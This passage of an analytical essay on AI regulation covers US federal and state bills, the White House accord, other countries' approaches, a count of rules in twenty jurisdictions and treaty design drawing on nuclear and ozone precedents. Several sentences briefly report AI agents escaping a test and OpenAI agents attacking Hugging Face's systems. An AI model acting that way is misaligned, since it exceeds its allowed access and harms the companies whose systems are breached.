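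The burden of complying with fifty sets of state rules is a real concern. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, pointed out in a December 2026 debate that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also argued that such conflicts hurt small companies most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA's claim that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less convincing, because the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

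However, blocking state laws fits badly with waiting for better information. If one state requires companies to report accidents and another requires outside audits, the federal government can see which rule works before it writes a national one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made this point in the December debate when he called the states "laboratories of democracy".

Fiefia's bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without a vote against it but died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

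The administration was also cautious about its own oversight. In late May 2026, it invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" that would endanger the American lead over China.

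The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical, but it cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Both versions made the access voluntary and ruled out a licensing system, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The executives had resisted the order even though it was voluntary, perhaps because they feared that it would become compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned about the "fiction of 'voluntarism'" in the order, and the government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 later that month gave his warning some support.

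The June order does provide for some learning. The White House fact sheet describes a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks, which would help officials decide which models need attention. But because the process is classified, legislators and the public would find it hard to use the results to decide whether the country needs a law.

### A federal bill that kept changing

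Two days after the order, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers to be more open about their models and given CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in law. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group immediately objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

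The override drew opposition from both sides. AI Central's *Passing The Buck* reports that Democrats, unions and consumer groups didn't want to lose the state laws, while Republicans and industry groups wanted to override more of them, including laws on how businesses use AI. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft. Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced it.

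In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). It would have stopped states from adding duties on these developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists several exceptions, including rules that protect children.

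The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stricter version. It would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stronger ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stricter version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

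The new version may not become law. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 seats in the next Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Still, the proposal moved a long way in five months. The summer's accidents with AI agents may have helped, but the timing suggests that the election mattered at least as much as new evidence about the technology.

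### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page document on the safety of frontier models. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

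The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control:

- Technical controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and make sure that the company fixes any problems.
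- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company should check them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the whole process and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a sentence that leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

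These are sensible measures, and the third goes beyond what most countries require. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the accord doesn't set out a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord also contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a case for deceiving consumers, but that would be a roundabout way to enforce a safety rule.

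The government would also learn little from the accord. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so officials would learn about a serious problem only if the company told them. A government that wants to learn from voluntary promises before turning them into law would need to see at least some of the results. Trump's task force later demanded incident reports, which would help if the administration enforces the demand.

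Trump's remarks at the signing suggest that he had other priorities. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. In the two-country model, a government with this attitude cares mainly about its lead, and more information about accidents might not change its mind.

### States that legislated

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most concern particular uses of AI. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, and since January 2026 it has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

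California's frontier AI law is probably the best example of learning before acting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. He also asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they published a report recommending more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which followed much of this advice.

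California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company the size of OpenAI. The law doesn't let the state block a release. It mostly produces information, like the cheap reporting rule in the invented example.

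New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado, by contrast, became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, in 2024. The legislature postponed the law, and xAI then challenged it in court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

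Colorado replaced its original law without applying it, so the state has no evidence of how the law would have worked or whether companies' warnings about its cost were accurate.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour government promised "appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful models in July 2024, and repeated the promise in 2025. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws for the coming session, listed 37 bills, none of them on AI. AI Central reports that ministers had decided to leave AI to existing regulators. In January they had asked 19 of these regulators, including those for finance, broadcasting and data protection, to publish plans for dealing with AI.

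Relying on existing regulators makes sense for many uses of AI. A financial regulator can already recognize unfair lending, whether a person or a program makes the decision. But no existing regulator is responsible for how a developer trains a frontier model or runs a dangerous test. The promised bill was supposed to cover those activities.

Britain has spent more than most countries on learning about frontier AI, so ministers can hardly say they lack evidence. Yet the AI Security Institute still has no legal right to see a model. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called existing law "patchy and confused" and recommended a new AI law that would give the institute legal status. OpenAI also called for AI-specific rules in Britain, as a later article on Mondaq notes, but the government had not yet even published a consultation.

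The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. They depend on American goodwill for access to models, and they could lose some of it by passing a law that annoyed Washington. If diplomacy was the main reason for the delay, further test results from the institute would not speed up the bill.

### China, South Korea and four countries that held back

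China has regulated one kind of AI service after another. Its binding rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those for synthetic images and voices in January 2023 and those for generative AI that August. Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content. The authorities published a draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023 and softened it within three months. For example, the draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy.

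This method lets the government act early and correct mistakes as it goes, much as Collingridge advised, though it is easier where officials can issue rules without having to win over a parliament. China has been slower to write a general AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

South Korea is the only middle power outside the EU with a broad AI law that puts binding duties on developers. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the law's first year so that companies could adjust. During that time, officials can find out which rules cause trouble, and companies already have a reason to prepare.

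Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no penalties. It asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful incidents and give advice. The law may be stronger than it sounds, because Japanese companies often treat official guidance as an instruction.

Canada came closer to a binding law, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the next government chose not to revive it. A voluntary code from 2023 remains, but major frontier developers haven't signed it.

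In March 2024, India told large online platforms to get official permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, and the government dropped the demand two weeks later. In its November 2025 guidelines, the government preferred existing laws and voluntary measures, and said new legislation could follow if gaps appeared.

Australia proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024. In December 2025 its government abandoned plans for a separate AI law and announced a safety institute to advise on whether existing laws were adequate. The institute could be the start of a serious attempt to learn, but Australia had already spent two years consulting the public on the same subject.

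### A count of rules in twenty middle powers

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much governments outside the United States and China have done to govern general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria.

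The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They read the original texts, and an outside expert checked the results for each place. They recorded an absence only after a full search found nothing. They found 101 relevant documents.

Sixteen of the twenty had rules or proposals in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. South Africa had nothing in any area after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April 2026, and Chile and Nigeria had only proposals.

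The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and checking AI, six were legally binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's law and one in South Korea's, applied to the companies that build models. (The paper is inconsistent here. According to its abstract, only the EU imposes such a duty.) Ninety of the 136 provisions allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and thirty provided for an independent assessor.

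Schwab and colleagues also found that governments were quicker to create bodies to test AI than to require companies to submit to tests. Thirty of the testing provisions gave the task to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to carry out a test. Schwab and colleagues call this "capacity first, obligation deferred". One would expect this pattern both from governments that want to learn before they act and from governments that want to look busy, so the count can't show which motive they had.

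Information often doesn't reach the people who could act on it. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing risks require anyone to send the result to a named authority. A comparison of incident rules in California and the EU also found no duty to report near misses. A company whose agent escaped from a test but did no serious harm might therefore not have to report it, even though a regulator could learn a great deal from the incident.

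The study's limits mostly concern how far its findings generalise. Schwab and colleagues chose the countries deliberately, partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general. They left out military rules and companies' voluntary commitments, and they built their four areas partly from European law, which helps the EU score well. A strict duty counts the same as a vague one. They recorded what the documents require rather than what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that people who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", which a count of binding laws would miss.

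A wait-and-see approach does not explain why so few rules bind developers. A middle power could hold back because it fears losing investment, doubts that it could enforce a rule against an American company, or thinks that the EU's rules will protect its people anyway. A Canadian expert attributed his country's reluctance to regulate to a policy of turning research into commercial products, which has little to do with waiting for evidence.

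### Which governments were waiting to learn

The table sorts the main cases by what governments did between 2023 and December 2026. The EU appears twice because it treated frontier models and high-risk uses differently.

| Response | Cases | Main reason the government gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning before acting | California, from the veto of 2024 to the law of 2025 | The earlier bill aimed at the wrong target |
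| | Britain | Existing regulators can deal with AI where people use it |
| | Australia, since December 2025 | Existing laws may be enough |
| Postponing or weakening adopted rules | EU rules on high-risk uses | Missing standards, simpler rules for business |
| | Colorado | The burden on companies |
| Replacing law with voluntary promises | US federal government | The race with China, the cost of many state laws |
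| | Canada | Priority for commercial growth, according to the expert interviewed |
| Acting | EU rules on general-purpose models | Risks that come from the model itself |
| | China | Social stability and security, alongside development |
| | South Korea | Public trust, alongside support for industry |
| | New York | Catastrophic risks that federal law doesn't cover |

Only California has clearly waited, learned and then acted. It said what was wrong with the first bill, asked for advice and passed a law after receiving it. Britain has learned but not acted. Australia's institute is too new to judge.

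The American federal government has a mixed record on gathering information. It has paid for some testing, but it has also tried to block state laws that would have produced incident reports. Its stated reasons for avoiding regulation are mostly about cost and competition with China. Those could be good reasons, but they don't depend on what anyone learns about the models.

In 2023 Chesterman observed that most states were waiting to see what AI would do before regulating it. This is still largely true of binding law. Schwab and colleagues found no middle power outside the EU and South Korea that legally requires developers to test their models. But governments knew far less in 2023 than they do now. Only a few outsiders had tested a frontier model, and no developer had admitted that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, one would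 expect governments to have passed more laws in response to the evidence of 2026.

Governments could reply that the evidence is still too thin to justify heavy rules, and they may be right about a cap on training. That answer would be easier to accept if they said what evidence would be enough. The great majority of the testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure.

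## Why international agreement has stalled and what could change the incentives

Governments have also put off binding rules between countries, even though they have met repeatedly. Between November 2023 and the end of 2026, they held four AI summits, set up two United Nations (UN) bodies and opened talks between the United States and China. The table shows what they agreed.

| Agreement | Who accepted it | Main content | Binding? |
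| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so countries should cooperate on its risks | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | Publish safety frameworks, and stop work on a model if its risks exceed the company's own limits | No |
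| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, the UK and the EU | Protect human rights and democracy when governments and companies use AI | Yes, for countries that ratify it |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN General Assembly | Create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or the UK | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | No |
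| UN resolution, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Sets up the panel and the dialogue | The two bodies can't bind anyone |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | No |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | Discuss risks and benefits, and set up a channel for incidents | No |

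### Four summits and two UN bodies

Britain called the meeting at Bletchley Park an AI Safety Summit. France called its later summit in Paris an "Action" summit, India called its own an "Impact" summit, and safety took up less of the agenda each time. In Seoul, governments said they would propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. These thresholds would mark the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. Governments did not agree on any in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

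The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could do so because the declaration committed its signatories to so little. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly criticize the UN, where negotiators who need everyone's consent tend to settle for whatever the most reluctant country will accept.

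The summits still produced something useful. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Reports, which give governments a common account of the evidence, and Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the same time. The UN's scientific panel could add to this. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than for their governments, and it reports once a year. But the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI and told it not to prescribe policy. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

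The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table, but it would do little to restrain a frontier developer. It mainly covers what public authorities do with AI, lets each country choose how to address the risks from private companies, and exempts national security. The United States signed it under President Biden but hasn't ratified it.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and didn't arrange a second session. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch new safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

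The first session took place that September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides.

A few days later the two governments announced the dialogue in nearly identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The quoted passages don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Washington said the next exchange would happen by November, and Beijing said in November.

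Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would share methods for testing models and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site udn (聯合新聞網) then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November.

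It is unclear whether that meeting took place, because no public report has confirmed that officials met or that they called it off. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", still described the meeting as due that month. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Trade disputes in November could have disrupted the AI talks between the US and China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department published rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States or obtaining them through Singapore and several other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. Beijing then held back, and on 24 November it extended its suspension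 of export limits on gallium and other minerals that American manufacturers need, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. But because the AI talks run through the same channel as these trade disputes, either government could cancel a safety meeting in protest over chips or tariffs.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen between these two events, on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according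 to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Another question in the Czech article is whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Biden and Xi had already made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

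Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. These remarks are consistent if he wants each country to regulate its own companies.

### Rivalry, inspection and the absent companies

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the lack of binding agreements mainly to what the two host countries want. The United States can regulate its developers at home whenever it chooses, so it has little to gain from a treaty that also restricts them, a point Leicht also makes. China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. Both countries also hope that the most advanced AI will bring a lasting strategic advantage. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said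 in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If his government believes this, it will reject any agreement that would narrow the lead, even one that would greatly improve safety.

Inspections were an obstacle to international agreements before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes a country's military weaknesses. Often no level of monitoring does both. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but an inspector who examines a model's weights could copy the model, and one who examines the training process could learn how to make a better one.

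Some proposed methods would reveal less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. An idle chip can return the answer in time, but one busy with an undeclared training run may not, and the auditor learns only that it was busy. The auditor must know where all the chips are, and can't distinguish a secret training run from another undeclared use. The method would also miss many dangerous activities. For instance, checking chips would not have shown that the test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face was badly secured.

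Organisations of states can include companies, although Chesterman's other complaint was that they exclude the ones that dominate AI. In the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and all four can vote. The AI summits also invited companies, and companies rather than states made the Seoul commitments.

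Giving companies a vote may also matter less than he suggests. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, but had no vote on the treaty that ended their production. Governments negotiated the treaty and passed laws that DuPont had to obey. They could do the same with OpenAI. But negotiators would need companies' knowledge to write sensible rules, and companies are more likely to share it candidly if they attend the negotiations.

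### A nuclear agency for AI

Several people, including Chesterman, have proposed an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something similar.

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined these aims in a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that already had weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

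A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh, sample and seal the material to check whether enough is missing to make a bomb. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If that much is missing, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council but can't punish it.

This system has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

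Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI research and check that each country properly regulates frontier training. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to take part by barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. He expects this to take years or decades. He would start with existing testing institutes, then add common safeguards and, later, trial inspections of data centres.

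AI suits this approach better than nuclear power does in one respect. Belfield reports that each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country also could not easily hide the largest training run possible by 2030, which he estimates would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.

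The rest of the nuclear inspection system is hard to copy for AI. Inspectors can notice a theft of plutonium because the owner has less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Enrichment levels also help inspectors judge a country's intentions, since most power stations need uranium enriched to about 5 per cent and bombs usually need about 90. With AI, the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and the same model can help fix a software flaw or exploit it.

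The nuclear bargain also exempts the countries that an AI agreement would most need to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An exact copy would require inspections in Brazil and Norway but exempt the United States and China, where companies train nearly all frontier models. Belfield wants the host countries to accept supervision too, but his main inducement gives the United States little reason to agree, because American companies design most of the chips and the American government already decides who may buy them.

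Belfield's plan depends on AI progress continuing to require ever more compute. He acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made large data centres unnecessary. The politics have also changed. When he wrote in September 2024, he could describe regulating frontier AI as US policy because Biden's executive order required developers to report large training runs. Trump revoked that order four months later.

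### How a treaty can make joining worthwhile

There is no world government to make countries keep their promises, so the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Once it is in place, no member should gain by leaving and no outsider should gain by staying out. In his simplest models, treaties attract many members only when they achieve little more than countries would have done anyway, and ambitious treaties attract few. The summit declarations on AI fit the first pattern well, since many countries signed them but they added little to what those countries would have done anyway.

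The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs, did much better. Barrett attributes its success largely to how negotiators designed it:

- It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. A country that joined early didn't risk bearing the cost almost alone.
- Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not import products such as refrigerators that contained them. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape the rules by moving to a country outside the treaty.
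- Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and every UN member had joined by 2009. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such trade measures. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

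The trade restrictions also worked because members wanted to impose them. The restrictions protected members' own factories from competitors that still used CFCs. A threat to punish outsiders is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the members more.

The earlier ten-country example shows how exclusion changes a country's incentives. Each country got 26 if all ten were strict, while a single lax country got 45, including 18 from business it took from the others. If the other nine refused to buy from it, it would lose that 18 and get 27. Any further penalty greater than 1 would then make it better off joining them.

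Refusing to trade with outsiders works only if enough countries take part. Suppose an outsider loses 0.25 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and 1 if it joins (4 from following the rules, minus 3 in safety benefits). It would stay out if there were three members, because it would lose only 0.75, but it would join if there were five, because staying out would lose it 1.25. Its joining would then increase the pressure on the next country. If the treaty takes effect only after five countries ratify it, no country has to follow the rules while there are too few members to make joining worthwhile.

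CFCs were an unusually easy case for international agreement. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American limits would cost $21 billion and bring about $1.36 trillion in benefits even if no other country followed, according to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had good reason to act alone. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. No harmless substitute can do the same work as a frontier model, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what regulating AI would be worth.

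### What a similar treaty on AI would need

A treaty on frontier AI could also take effect only once its members accounted for a set share of the industry, perhaps measured by compute. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. A threshold of two-thirds would therefore give the United States a veto, and a threshold of 90 per cent would probably require both countries. Requiring both would reassure each that it wasn't restraining itself alone, but the treaty would then take effect only if both preferred mutual restraint to no restraint.

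Treaty members could refuse to buy AI services from companies in countries that stayed out, but only if they needed those services less than the companies needed them as customers. The EU might be large enough to make this threat, but a European ban on American models would immediately hurt thousands of European businesses. The threat would be much more credible if the United States were in the treaty and the target were a smaller country hoping to become a regulatory haven.

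The ban also couldn't cover everything. The Montreal negotiators considered banning goods made with CFCs as well as goods that contained them, but members later decided this was impractical because customs officers couldn't identify goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. Similarly, a government could block an AI service at its border but could hardly identify every foreign product designed with the help of a banned model.

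Controlling chips would give governments more leverage, provided that frontier AI keeps depending on chips that only a few companies can make and that governments can track. Both conditions are in doubt. According to the Hindustan Times article, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The November rules are meant to close these routes, but they also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent says China is already ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it can legally buy, although he thinks Chinese chips are many years behind.

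Washington also uses chip controls to preserve its lead, which makes them less useful for a safety treaty. A chip ban is an incentive to accept inspections only if accepting them would end the ban. The United States would therefore need to be willing to sell China better chips in exchange for verified safety rules, but in November 2026 it was becoming less willing to do so.

A treaty could start by verifying what outsiders can observe, such as the location of large data centres and the number of chips in them. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every sale and auditing owners at random. These checks could support a limit on the size of training runs, as long as size remained a good guide to danger. A rule about how carefully companies test their models would need inspectors inside the companies, so it would require much more trust between governments.

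A group of middle powers could also start an agreement without the host countries. Several control something the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Members could agree to require the same tests and incident reports from any developer that sells to them. Australia, for instance, would gain far more from this than from approaching OpenAI on its own.

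A coalition like this depends on its members standing together when Washington objects. Britain's difficulty in getting access to new American models in September shows how easily the United States can put pressure on one ally at a time. A government with a valuable company also has to consider that company's sales. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has opposed an American bill to tighten limits on exports of chipmaking machines to China and insisted that export controls were a Dutch decision, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He also joined China in a statement supporting international rules for military AI. The Netherlands is evidently willing to disagree with Washington, but in this case it did so to keep trade open rather than restrict it.

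### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better treaty design can end the deadlock. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction unacceptable, and that governments should prepare for one now. They examine three earlier crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a strong example of international coordination. It destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values and froze credit in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to act. They also understood roughly how the panic was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic cooperation, a new Financial Stability Board monitored risks, and the Basel III standards required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but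 had little say in these reforms.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the attack that evening by registering a web address. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response informally, and Britain later centralised how it handles such attacks. But WannaCry led to very little international governance, because no institution had the authority or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, though they note that UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015.

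The response to COVID-19 is a warning for efforts to regulate AI internationally. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but countries responded separately, with measures ranging from Sweden's mostly voluntary ones to China's strict quarantines. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the full toll range from about 19 million to 36 million. WHO members didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they postponed the difficult question of how to share virus samples and vaccines. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not take part.

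Wilkinson and colleagues draw four conditions from these cases. Leaders must present the event as a shared crisis rather than an isolated failure. Someone whom others accept as legitimate must have the authority to act quickly. Institutions or procedures for turning decisions into rules must already exist. And enough of the important players must still want the reforms after the panic passes.

These conditions are sensible, but three cases can't establish that coordination requires a crisis. All three are crises, chosen to show different kinds of response, so the paper can't compare them with agreements reached without one. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, for example, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967, before anyone had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Montreal Protocol is harder to classify. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, which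 alarmed the public, but governments signed before they had proof that CFCs were causing the hole and before it had caused any great disaster.

Financial regulation is also a weaker precedent for a binding treaty than it looks, because countries choose whether to write the Basel III standards into their own laws, and the Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members. These voluntary standards worked fairly well because regulators already knew one another and investors were wary of badly capitalised banks.

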